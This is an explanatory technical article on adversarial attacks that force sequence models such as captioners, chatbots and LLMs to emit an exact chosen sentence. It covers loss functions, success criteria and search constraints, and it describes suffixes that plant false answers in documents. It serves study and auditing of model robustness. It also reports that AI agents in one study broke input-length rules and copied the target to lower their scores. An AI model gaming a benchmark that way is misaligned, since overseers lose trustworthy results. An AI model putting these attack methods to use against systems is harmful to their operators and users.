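# Adversarial attacks that force a sequence model to produce an exact output

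## What does it mean to force an exact output?

An exact-output attack is an attempt to make a sequence model produce a string chosen in advance, token for token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model may be a translation system, an image captioner, a speech recogniser or a chatbot. Much of the research on fooling neural networks has the simpler aim of making a classifier give a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. What should count as success is less obvious when the output is a sentence.

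In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) asked whether any input could make a chatbot insult its user. They trained the chatbot on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of chats in which one person helps another with problems on the Ubuntu operating system. These conversations are mostly friendly, so abusive replies would be unexpected. He and Glass wrote a list of malicious replies, such as "shut up", and searched for an input that would produce each one. They listed "oh shut up" and "well shut up" as separate targets. Under an exact criterion, an input that produces "oh shut up" when the target is "shut up" counts as a failure, even though it shows that the chatbot can insult a user.

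### How the model writes a reply

A sequence model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a vocabulary that its builders fix in advance. He and Glass gave the Ubuntu model a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in its training data, plus one "unknown word" token for everything else. No search could therefore make the model produce a target containing a rarer word. Word pieces largely remove that limit, because a model can combine several of them to spell a rare word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the *Machine Translation* chapter of their textbook on language processing, give 8,000 to 32,000 pieces as a common vocabulary size.

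At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens it has already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output y gives the probability of the whole output:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a complete reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For the target "shut up", the product has three factors because He and Glass count the end-of-sequence token, which stops the writing, as part of the target. Without it, "shut up and reboot" would also count as a success. With made-up probabilities of 0.3 for "shut", 0.9 for "up" after "shut", and 0.5 for stopping there, the complete reply has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135.

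A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text by picking each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Operators can adjust the randomness with the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

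Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 or "ok" with probability 0.4. After "ok", a second "ok" is very likely, so "ok ok" has a total probability of 0.28. The best continuation of "yes" is another "yes", for a total of 0.20. Greedy decoding still starts with "yes", because it picks the most probable token at each step and cannot revise earlier choices. An attacker who wants "ok ok" from a greedy decoder therefore has to make each target token the most probable one at its step, not just give the whole output a high probability. Translation systems usually reduce this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs (generally five to ten) and compares them as it extends them.

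When the model samples its output, success is a matter of degree. The reply with probability 0.135 comes out about once in seven tries, and researchers have to decide whether that is often enough to count. He and Glass set the threshold at the average log-probability per word that the model gives to real replies in held-out conversations. A run of common words can raise a sentence's average even when its nasty part remains very improbable, so they also used a stricter test on the least probable word.

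If every token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding produces the target every time, while plain sampling produces it about six times in a thousand. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, practitioners do not use greedy decoding with large language models because the text is generic and repetitive. An exact match under greedy decoding is repeatable, but it does not predict what users of a live chatbot will see.

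The Ubuntu model had an encoder that turned the user's message into vectors and a decoder that wrote the reply from them. Translation systems and speech recognisers often have the same structure. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama have only a decoder, which continues a text, so the prompt and reply form one sequence. This difference matters little for forcing an output, because the probability of the output is the same product of next-token probabilities in both designs. Jurafsky and Martin describe the decoder of a translation system as "essentially a conditional language model". Both designs map an input sequence to an output sequence one token at a time, so both can be called sequence-to-sequence models. The input x can also be something other than text, such as a picture for a captioner.

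One practical difference remains, because an attacker who can only type messages to a deployed chatbot usually controls only part of x. The operator's instructions, called the system prompt, come before the user's message in x.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example, in the classic sense, is an input altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it a little more widely, as a modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker picked.

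An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients, and so can compute how a small change to the input would shift the output probabilities. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Definitions of "white-box" vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who also know the training data, and would call an attacker with only the model and its weights "gray-box". Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, require only access to the model's parameters.

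Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on chatbots and the applications around them. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to bypass restrictions developers place on a model's outputs. Prompt injection exploits applications that combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The untrusted text may come from the user or, in indirect prompt injection, from a web page or document the attacker controls.

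Neither term implies an exact output. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get a forbidden answer rarely cares how the answer is worded. Conversely, making the Ubuntu chatbot say "shut up" would not be a jailbreak, because nobody had trained it to refuse anything.

### From any damage to the whole string

For classifiers, it is usually enough to distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. Roth and colleagues found no standard set of goals for attacks on sequence-to-sequence models, so they defined their own. They class attacks that merely degrade the output as untargeted and divide targeted attacks into five kinds: (a) changing one given output token to anything else, (b) changing every output token, (c) changing particular tokens to other particular tokens, (d) getting chosen tokens to appear anywhere in the output, and (e) finding an incorrect input that yields a specific output sequence.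 They cite only one paper for (e). Their survey's illustration is an attack on an English-to-German translator, in which altering one digit in a Fahrenheit temperature turned 100°F into 22°C in the German.

Two goals from elsewhere in the literature, words at fixed positions and a fixed opening, fill out the range. Suppose the Ubuntu chatbot's normal reply to some message is "try a clean install", and the tester's target is "i will kill you", which was on He and Glass's list. These invented replies would each satisfy one goal and fail the stricter ones below it:

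| Goal | The attack succeeds if | A reply that passes | Kind in Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any degradation | the reply gets worse by some measure | "try clean a a install" | untargeted |
| No shared words | no word of the normal reply survives | "which version is this" | (b) |
| Keyword | "kill" appears somewhere | "just kill the process" | (d) |
| Fixed positions | "will" is the second word and "kill" the third | "that will kill it" | (c), roughly |
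| Prefix | the reply begins "i will kill" | "i will kill the process" | not listed |
| Complete string | the reply is the target and then stops | "i will kill you" | (e) |

Only the last reply is a threat. "Kill" is an everyday word in Ubuntu support, where people kill processes, and He and Glass give this as a reason for targeting whole sentences. Targeting keywords can also make sense. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), a study of attacks on translation and summarisation models, gives the example of a German sentence about a policeman helping protesters. Changing "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests) reverses its meaning. Whether a keyword is enough depends on how much harm that word does by itself.

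The goals in the lower four rows are nested. Any output that matches the complete string also matches its prefix, the words at their positions and the keyword, so the complete string can never be easier to force than a part of it. The upper rows do not fit this order as neatly, because a reply can contain the keyword and still keep most of its original words. Cheng and colleagues judge the keyword goal to be harder in practice than the no-shared-words goal, but a common enough keyword would surely reverse that ranking. They skip the loosest goal because the changed word may be only "the" or "a".

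Their formula for the no-shared-words goal is also looser than their written description, which requires an output that shares nothing with the original. The formula compares the two outputs position by position, so an output that kept every original word but shifted each by one place could pass.

The idea of forcing words at fixed positions comes from image captioning. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines a partial caption, in which the attacker dictates the words at certain positions and leaves the rest free. A complete caption is the special case with every position dictated. The probability of a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete captions that fit it. With several free positions and thousands of possible words for each, that sum quickly has too many terms to compute. A prefix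 is easier because all the free positions come after the dictated ones. The probabilities of the possible continuations add up to one, so the probability of the prefix is the product of the first few factors in the chain rule.

Xu and colleagues call both of their attacks exact because the attacker's chosen words must appear in exactly the positions the attacker specified. Under the stricter definition, the whole output must match the target token for token, so only kind (e) in Roth and colleagues' scheme qualifies. A prefix target or a partial caption fixes part of the output and leaves the rest unconstrained. A target that does not include the end-of-sequence token is a prefix target, however long it is.

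### Near a given input, or anywhere at all

An attack also needs a rule about the input, and on this the literature splits.

Most of these attacks start from a real input and allow only small changes to it. Cheng and colleagues take an existing sentence and penalise the attack for the words it replaces. Xu and colleagues add noise to a photograph and keep the noise too faint for people to notice. Roth and colleagues describe similar constraints for text, such as requiring that the altered sentence keep its meaning or not look suspicious to a reader. The resulting perturbed input is alarming because it differs so little from the original.

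He and Glass dropped the requirement and looked for any input that makes the model produce the target, whether or not it resembles a message that a user once typed. They call this a trigger input. They reasoned that a support agent should not abuse a customer no matter what the customer wrote, so closeness to some harmless message doesn't matter. Dropping the requirement makes the search space far larger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and messages of up to 15 words, the Ubuntu model had about 10⁶⁷ possible inputs. That is too many to try, so a search that finds no trigger input may have missed one.

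When He and Glass searched without any constraint, they usually found ungrammatical inputs that real customers would be unlikely to type. They therefore also ran the search with the requirement that the input be about as probable per word as ordinary sentences, according to a separate language model trained on the same conversations. The input still did not have to resemble any particular message.

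Whether the existence of a trigger input matters depends on the task. For a translator, "I will kill you" is the right output when it is a correct translation of the source sentence, which is why kind (e) specifies an incorrect input. Similarly, a language model that follows instructions will often output a sentence when told to repeat it. Finding such an input reveals little, so a tester has to decide which inputs count before the search begins.

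## Why is a chosen sentence harder to force than a wrong label?

A targeted attack on an image classifier with 1,000 classes has to raise one score above 999 others. To force a 16-token output (counting the end-of-sequence token) from a model that uses greedy decoding and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attack has to raise each target token's score above 49,999 others at its own step. One input has to satisfy all 799,984 comparisons across the 16 steps.

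*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible continuations of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 16-token continuation has 50,000¹⁶ classes, or about 1.5 × 10⁷⁵. This number overstates the difficulty, because the model picks one token at a time. The attack succeeds if the target token beats the 49,999 others at each of the 16 positions, which makes 799,984 comparisons. These comparisons also depend on each other, because once a chatbot has written "shut", the word "up" is already likely.

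Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, tested whether fooling a classifier is enough to fool a captioner that relies on it. In their captioner, Show-and-Tell, an image-recognition network extracts features from the picture and a second network writes the caption. They used two standard attacks on 800 pictures to make the recognition network give a randomly chosen wrong label, and both attacks worked every time. They then captioned the altered pictures and looked for any word from the wrong label or its broader categories, so "food" would count for "broccoli". Such a word appeared in 34.5% of the captions for one attack and 22.4% for the other. When they instead optimised the noise to produce a specific caption, they got that exact caption for 95.8% of 1,000 pictures. Reliably forcing a sentence therefore required an attack designed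 for the sentence, but on pictures that attack succeeded almost as often as the label attacks did at forcing labels.

### How small doubts compound

If the model samples its output, the probability of a target sentence is a product with one factor per token, while a label has only one factor. If an attack raises every token of a 16-token target to a probability of 0.95, the whole target has a probability of 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. At 0.90 per token, it has a probability of about 0.19. For an even chance of producing the whole target, each token needs a probability of about 0.958 if the target has 16 tokens, and about 0.993 if it has 100.

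A high average probability can hide one unlikely token, so He and Glass also checked the least probable word. If fifteen tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.10, the average is 0.93, but the model produces the full target less than one time in eleven.

In practice, success falls with length faster than this arithmetic suggests. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token gibberish prompts that would make two open chat models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, write a given sentence. For targets of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna and 71% on LLaMA-2 (the versions with 7 billion parameters). For targets above 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10% respectively. If each token carried the same risk of failure, Vicuna's 91% at 10 tokens would fall only to about 75% at 30. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences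 the first few tokens, because each later token also depends on the text written so far.

### What else separates a sentence from a label

**Early errors spread.** Each factor in the product is the probability of a target token given that the model has already written the correct tokens before it. Researchers often measure accuracy with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct beginning of the target at every step. When the model writes on its own, it continues from its own mistakes.

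In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models reproduce passages from books by optimising a single input vector for each passage. The vector is a list of numbers that takes the place of a token and need not match any real one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got 99.1% of the tokens right with teacher forcing but only 0.4% under greedy decoding. Nearly all the errors with teacher forcing were in the first two positions, probably because those tokens had little or no correct text before them. In other runs, on 1,568-token passages, accuracy with teacher forcing was 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per passage on average. Greedy accuracy was still only 40%, and the spread of the scores implies that most passages were reproduced either almost completely or hardly at all.

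The same clustering appears in captions. When Xu and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, 44% of the captions matched the target exactly, and about 66% of the target words were in place on average. If each word had independently had a 66% chance, a ten-word caption would have come out whole less than 2% of the time. The failed captions must have had only about 40% of their words in place. (Chen and colleagues got their much higher 95.8% on another copy of Show-and-Tell, and they let the noise grow until the attack worked. Xu and colleagues fixed the trade-off between noise and success in advance.)

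**An exact-output attack fails if even one token is wrong.** One of Chen and colleagues' altered pictures shows a stop sign, and the captioner's first choice for it was "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." Its second choice had "sitting" instead of "laying". The two captions are equivalent for most purposes, but an exact-output attack counts the second as a failure. Near misses also fail in an attack on a classifier, but there are at most 999 of them, while a 16-token target has 799,984 variants that differ from it in a single token.

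**The output has to stop.** To produce an exact output, a model must write the target sentence and then stop, a requirement that doesn't apply to a label. Cherepanova and Zou count an "exact match" whenever the output includes the target. Of six successful examples that they print together, five continue past the target, often with a helpful extra sentence. Under the stricter definition, those five attacks hit only a prefix target. Fort and Tarasov et al. also check only the target tokens, so the strict success rates could be lower than those reported.

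A classifier can output any of its labels, but a decoder has learned which word sequences are likely, so an unusual target sentence goes against its training at every step. Chen and colleagues expected that a captioner could never write a passive sentence if its training captions contained none, so they chose targets from captions the model had already produced for other pictures. Their 95.8% success rate is therefore for sentences in the model's usual style. In a small test of other styles, Xu and colleagues got passive sentences from only one of three captioners and attributive clauses from none.

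Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much harder odd text is to force. They also optimised one input vector per passage, and counted how many tokens Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce with at least 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. The limit was 1,568 tokens for passages from books and 792 for random words. The vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, roughly 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. The vector seems to have a fairly fixed capacity, and ordinary prose uses less of it per token because the model can already predict much of what comes next.

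Cherepanova and Zou found a similar pattern with prompts. They could make the smaller Vicuna model produce 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia articles but only 35% of those from corporate emails, which were less predictable to the model. They saw no clear trend across individual sentences, though, and with only four datasets it is hard to separate the effect of predictability from that of length.

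**An attacker can't change a word by a small amount.** They can make a pixel slightly darker, check whether the target has become more probable, and continue in the same direction, but a user can't type anything halfway between "install" and "reboot". Cheng and colleagues tried treating the input words of a summarisation model as continuous vectors, optimising those, and then replacing each one with the nearest real word. This failed on all 100 inputs, even with the easier goal of forcing keywords. They explain the failure by noting that the nearest real word can still be far from the optimised vector.

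### What makes a sentence easier

Unlike most attacks on classifiers, attacks on language models often do not have to stay close to an original input. The attacker can fill the prompt with nonsense and, if that fails, make it longer. When Cherepanova and Zou extended their prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, their success rate at making LLaMA-2 produce the Wikipedia sentences rose from 40% to 67%.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, saw the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. With 20-token prompts they forced 97.9% of the targets that were no longer than the prompt, but success dropped sharply for longer ones. They then retried 39 of the long targets that had failed, with 40-token prompts and twice the budget, and all 39 worked. Length seems to be much less of a barrier when the input can grow along with the output.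 (This was an attack on the model itself; prompts that they built on one open model and replayed unchanged on another never produced the exact string.)

A long target also gives the search more information. The attacker knows every word of it, so the search can measure at each position how far the target token is from being the model's top choice. Xu and colleagues attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner that attends to the image again at every word. One of their two methods forced complete captions 99.3% of the time, but success fell to 91.5% when they left one word free and to 56% with three free words. The search did worse because the attacker no longer knew which words would fill the gaps, and the words after a gap depend on what fills it. This happened even though any caption that matches the complete target also matches the partial one.

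Language models are also good at repeating text from their prompt, which gives an attacker a shortcut that a classifier doesn't offer. Hayase and colleagues started their search from a prompt that repeated the target as many times as would fit. For 161 of 574 targets, this prompt worked without any search. When they started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 targets.

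### Is the output or the input the harder part?

He and Glass first let the inputs to the Ubuntu chatbot be arbitrary continuous vectors, and searched for ones that produced a target reply under greedy decoding. They found inputs for 95% of 500 ordinary replies but only 7.2% of 1,000 malicious ones. Discrete input cannot explain that gap, because both searches used continuous vectors. The difference has to lie in the replies, and the chatbot had learned from mostly friendly conversations.

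Repeating the search with a penalty that pushed the inputs towards real words lowered the hit rates to 63.4% and 1.7%. Replacing the resulting vectors with actual words lowered both rates to zero. But the chatbot had given all the ordinary replies to real messages, so an input made of words certainly existed for each of them. Rounding vectors to words is therefore a bad way to search, and its failure is weak evidence about how many targets can be produced with words.

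Modern models can be made to produce very long chosen outputs when the input is continuous. Tarasov and colleagues extended their target one token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced everything so far without error. With this method, a single input vector made Llama-3.1-8B produce an average of 1,438 tokens exactly under greedy decoding.

Fort compared changing continuous vectors with swapping tokens on one small model, Pythia-70M, using random tokens as targets. Changing the vector at one input position could force about 24 output tokens. Swapping tokens took about 8 input tokens to force a single output token, which makes it roughly 200 times weaker per input position. Most of that gap may come from capacity, since the vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens carries about 16 bits. Per bit of input, swapping tokens was the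 more efficient attack. The figure of 8 is not a general rule, because Fort's search made a single pass through the prompt, and Hayase and colleagues often needed only about one prompt token per target token when the targets were ordinary sentences.

Attacks on image captioners and speech recognisers can show how much of the difficulty remains when the output is a sentence but the input can be changed in small continuous steps. The captioning results suggest that very little can remain, but speech looks less simple. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) describes a search for one snippet of sound that would force the same transcript when played before any recording. The success rate was about 2% for a ten-word line adapted from Hamlet, and zero for a much longer sentence about Sisyphus. Length may not be the only reason for these low rates,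 because a snippet that has to work on every recording is harder to find than noise made for one picture.

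## How is a chosen sentence turned into a loss to minimise?

Almost every input fails to produce the exact target sentence, so checking only for success would give a search no way to rank the failed inputs. The search instead minimises a loss, a number that falls as an input gets closer to producing the target.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, start from a yes-or-no condition: the prompt's greedy completion must be the target. This condition has no useful gradient because greedy decoding picks the top token at each step, so most small changes to the input leave every pick the same, while a few switch a pick abruptly. They therefore use the log-probability of the target instead, which changes smoothly.

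### The token-forcing loss

Taking the logarithm of the chain rule turns its product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives something to minimise:

L(x; y) = −log P(y | x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)]

This is the token-forcing loss. It is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and it grows without limit as the target becomes less likely. In the earlier example, "shut", "up" and the end-of-sequence token had probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.20, 0.11 and 0.69, which add up to a loss of 2.00. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train a model, but they do it by adjusting the weights, whereas an attacker adjusts only the input.

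The attacker computes these terms with teacher forcing. To score "up", the model reads the input followed by "shut", even if its own first word would have been "try". If it continued from "try", the second term would measure how likely "up" is after "try", when the target needs "up" after "shut". Feeding in the target also gives the search information about later tokens while the first one is still wrong.

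This shortcut is harmless as long as every target token is the model's top choice. A greedy decoder then writes the first target token, so the text fed in at the second step is what the decoder would have written anyway, and the same holds for every later step. After one wrong token, the decoder's own text no longer matches the text fed in, as Tarasov and colleagues found.

Some researchers divide the loss by the number of target tokens, including He and Glass, and Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026). *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI coding agents write new attack algorithms, defines the loss as a sum, although the algorithms it describes use the average. For a single target, the choice doesn't affect which input is best, but it changes what a loss value means. An average loss of 0.2 per token means the whole target has a probability of 0.55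 if it is three tokens long, and about 0.00005 if it is fifty.

Small details of the target string can matter too. Dinh Ho and colleagues append 20 optimised tokens to a document so that a model answers a question from the document even when the document is wrong, as in one example where it states that the BBC develops macOS. Their target is the planted answer, a full stop and the token that ends the model's turn. They needed that last token for Google's Gemma, but it made no difference for Llama or Mistral. *PAL* (2024), a paper on attacking chat models, reports that Llama-2 strongly tends to start its replies with a space. Attacks on its safety training worked considerably more often when the target also began with one.

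### A lower loss can still fail

Suppose that a target has three tokens and a search has found two candidate inputs:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the target tokens | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Strongest rival at the third step | 0.60 | at most 0.45 |
| Token-forcing loss | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| Greedy decoding | fails | succeeds |
| Chance of the target under sampling | 27% | 17% |

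Input A has the lower loss, but a greedy decoder writes the rival token at the third step. With input B, the decoder picks the right token at every step, though never with high confidence. If the operator samples from the model instead, the loss ranks the two inputs correctly, because A is more likely to produce the target. The ranking is wrong only when the decoder is greedy, because it then picks a top token with probability 0.55 just as reliably as one with probability 0.95.

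A low enough loss does guarantee success. Jones and colleagues note that greedy decoding must produce the target if the target's total probability is at least 0.5. That threshold corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, whatever the length of the target. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so each target token must have a probability of at least 0.5 at its step, and no other token can have more, though at exactly 0.5 there could be a tie.

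The threshold of one half can't be any lower. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper on training language models, describes how to construct a model whose most probable output has any chosen probability up to one half, yet greedy decoding picks a wrong first token. But the threshold is hard to meet when the target is long, because every token then has to be almost certain. Jones and colleagues often got the target under greedy decoding at much lower probabilities, so a search that accepted only inputs above the threshold would reject many that work.

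### Losses that ignore tokens once they win

He and Glass keep the log-probabilities but give less weight to the tokens that are already winning:

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σₜ wₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here wₜ is a small number ε if the target token is already the top choice at step t, and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.01 (a value chosen for illustration) and without dividing by m, the loss is 1.20 for input A and 0.02 for input B, so the successful input now has the lower loss. If a later change to the input means a token is no longer the top choice, its weight returns to 1. When He and Glass target sampling instead of greedy decoding, they reduce a token's weight once its log-probability passes a threshold.

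The other common remedy is a margin loss, also called a hinge loss. It uses the logits, which are the raw scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. If zₜ(k) is the logit of token k at step t, the version that Chen and colleagues used for captions is:

L(x; y) = Σₜ max{−κ, maxₖ≠yₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(yₜ)}

The inner difference is the strongest rival's logit minus the target token's, so it is positive when the target token trails and negative when it leads. The outer maximum keeps each term from falling below −κ, so increasing a target token's lead beyond κ does not reduce the loss. A difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so input A's third token contributes log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69. With κ = 0, input A scores 0.69 and input B scores 0. Apart from ties, a score of zero means that greedy decoding produces the target sentence.

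The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says its benefit is that it drops to zero once the classifier gives the wrong label, so the optimiser then only has to make the change to the image smaller. *PAL* gives a different reason for using it on language models: it avoids the vanishing gradients of the softmax (the function that turns logits into probabilities). The paper also reports that the loss works better in practice. Chen and colleagues got similar results on captions with the margin loss and the plain log-probability, so the advantage probably depends on the model and the search method.

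Chen and colleagues set κ to 1 in most of their experiments, which requires each target token to be about 2.7 times as probable as its strongest rival. However, a positive κ can bring back the original problem. If the strongest rival has a probability of 0.45 at every step of input B, then with κ = 1, input A scores −1 − 1 + 0.69 = −1.31 and input B scores about −0.60, so the failing input again gets the better (lower) score. In general, only a score below −(m − 1)κ, here −2, guarantees success. Running the decoder on promising candidates is safer than relying on any of these losses alone.

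As printed, the sum in Chen and colleagues' margin loss stops one token before the end symbol, which their log-probability loss includes. Taken literally, the margin loss doesn't push the model to stop after the target.

### When there is no fixed sentence

A keyword attack has no target sentence, so the loss can't compare the output with one position by position. Cheng and colleagues use a margin loss that lets keyword k appear anywhere:

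L = minₜ max{−κ, maxᵧ≠ₖ zₜ(y) − zₜ(k)}

The loss measures how far the keyword's score is below the top word's at each position and keeps only the smallest gap. If "kill" is behind by 4, 0.5 and 3 at three positions, the loss is 0.5 and the search works on the second position. For several keywords, Cheng and colleagues sum one such term per keyword.

Two keywords can then compete for the same position. In an example from Chen and colleagues, who had used the same kind of loss on captions, "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely choices for the second word. The loss is small because both rank near the top, but only one of them can be the second word. Both groups address this by blocking a position for the other keywords once one keyword is the most likely word there. Chen and colleagues replace the blocked term with a large constant, and Cheng and colleagues use infinity. Cheng and colleagues'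 printed formula blocks the position for every keyword, including the one already there, which would make the loss ignore that keyword. Their description makes clear that they meant only the other keywords, and Chen and colleagues' formula correctly exempts the keyword already in place.

A keyword attack also does not specify which text to feed in at each step. Chen and colleagues start with the model's caption for the unaltered picture. After a number of optimisation steps, they have the model write a new caption, feed that in instead, and repeat. The loss is only approximate between updates, because inserting a keyword changes which words are likely to follow it.

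To force an output that shares no word with the original, Cheng and colleagues reverse the roles in the margin loss. If sₜ is the original output's word at position t, the loss is:

L = Σₜ max{−κ, zₜ(sₜ) − maxᵧ≠ₛₜ zₜ(y)}

Each term falls as the original word loses its lead, whichever word replaces it. Cheng and colleagues also judge success position by position, so their test shares the formula's loophole for shifted words.

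### What counts as a hit

He and Glass call a success a "hit" and define three kinds. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a fourth criterion, used in research on whether language models reproduce their training text.

- **Greedy hit:** greedy decoding produces exactly the target.
- **Average hit:** the mean log-probability of the target's tokens is above a threshold T.
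- **Minimum hit:** the log-probability of the least likely token is above T.
- **Probability threshold:** the probability of the whole target under sampling is at least some fixed value, such as 0.001.

The greedy criterion does not count any target that the model would produce only by sampling. Input A, for example, fails the criterion even though a chatbot that samples would write the target about once in four tries.

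A target can pass the average test even if one of its words is extremely improbable. For one of their Ubuntu models, He and Glass set T to −3.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.019 per word. Suppose the target is "well i will kill you", which has six tokens including the end-of-sequence token. If "kill" has a probability of one in a million and the other five tokens have 0.5 each, the mean log-probability is −2.88. This is above T, so the target passes, even though the model would almost never write the one word that makes it a threat. The target fails the minimum test because the log-probability of "kill" is −13.8, which is below T.

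The minimum test also has a weakness. A six-token target passes if every token is just above the threshold, but its total probability is then only about 5 in 100 billion. The previous target, which failed, has a total probability of about 3 in 100 million, so it would turn up roughly 600 times as often. The threshold comes from real replies, and any particular real reply is also very unlikely. A hit therefore means that the abusive reply is about as plausible under the model as an ordinary one, but it doesn't measure how often users would see that reply.

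A tester needs the probability of the whole target, but a fixed threshold on it becomes stricter for each token as the target gets longer. With a threshold of 0.001, a three-token target needs an average probability of 0.10 per token, while a 50-token target needs about 0.87. The target's probability also depends on the sampling settings. The 0.001 threshold comes from work that allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain.

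Looser checks on the text can count failures as successes. Dinh Ho and colleagues considered checking only the first tokens of an answer, or whether the planted answer appears anywhere in it. But the models often named the planted answer and then rejected it. Both checks counted some answers as successes even without the optimised suffix, on questions the researchers had chosen because the models rejected the document's claim. The researchers instead had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read each full answer, and its verdicts closely matched a human's. That suits a test of whether a model accepts a claim, but an exact-output attack can be checked by simply comparing two strings.

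### Which inputs the search may use

In most attacks, the attacker can change only part of the input. Dinh Ho and colleagues compute the loss on a prompt that contains the document, the suffix and the question, but they change only the suffix. If an input has to work in several contexts, the attacker can average the losses over all of them. They did this to find one suffix for many documents. They found that a suffix optimised for one question did not work on related questions or in later turns of the conversation unless they added those to the loss. Doing the same amount of extra search on the first turn alone did not help.

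Beyond that, researchers restrict the input either with a hard rule or with a penalty added to the loss:

minimise L(x; y) + λR(x)

R measures how undesirable the input is, and λ sets the weight of R in the loss. If λ is too high, the search returns an input that scores well on R but doesn't make the model produce the chosen sentence.

The loss includes a penalty that keeps the altered input close to the original. For pictures, Chen and colleagues penalise the squared size of the change. Cheng and colleagues explain that this works badly for text because very small changes add almost nothing to a squared penalty. The optimiser therefore shifts every word's vector a little, and nearly every word ends up replaced by another. They instead add up the unsquared sizes of the changes, one for each word (a method called group lasso). Even a tiny change then adds to the loss in proportion to its size,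 so the optimiser changes only a few words. A second penalty keeps each altered vector close to the vector of some real word, which helps because the algorithm has to replace the vector with a real word at every step.

**Fluency.** To get inputs that users might type, He and Glass set R to the average negative log-probability per word under their separate language model. They switch this penalty off once the input is probable enough. Jones and colleagues use a similar term, and sometimes also fix the opening words of the prompt, for example to "She said". Both terms are averages, so an input can score well on them despite one strange word among common ones, as it can with the average hit. A probable input also isn't always sensible. When He and Glass attacked a model trained on telephone transcripts, some of the inputs that passed their test were largely stammered repetitions, which are common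 in transcribed speech.

A longer input gives the search more tokens to adjust, so methods should be compared at the same input length. *Claudini* gives each method 15 input tokens and a fixed amount of computing to force 10 random output tokens. In a related experiment, an AI agent that had run out of real improvements made the input longer than the rules allowed and started from the best input found in earlier runs. Its reported loss fell dramatically, but the gains did not carry over to new test cases.

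**No copying of the target.** Jones and colleagues do not let the prompt share any token with the target, because otherwise the search can find prompts that the model just repeats. *Claudini* had no such rule, and its inputs were longer than its targets. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the target into the starting input. The average loss on new targets was 0.04 with this shortcut and 0.24 with the best method that didn't use it. The researchers called the shortcut valid but excluded it from the main comparison because they were looking for better search algorithms. A ban on shared tokens is easy to get around, since the same word with a capital letter is often a different token.

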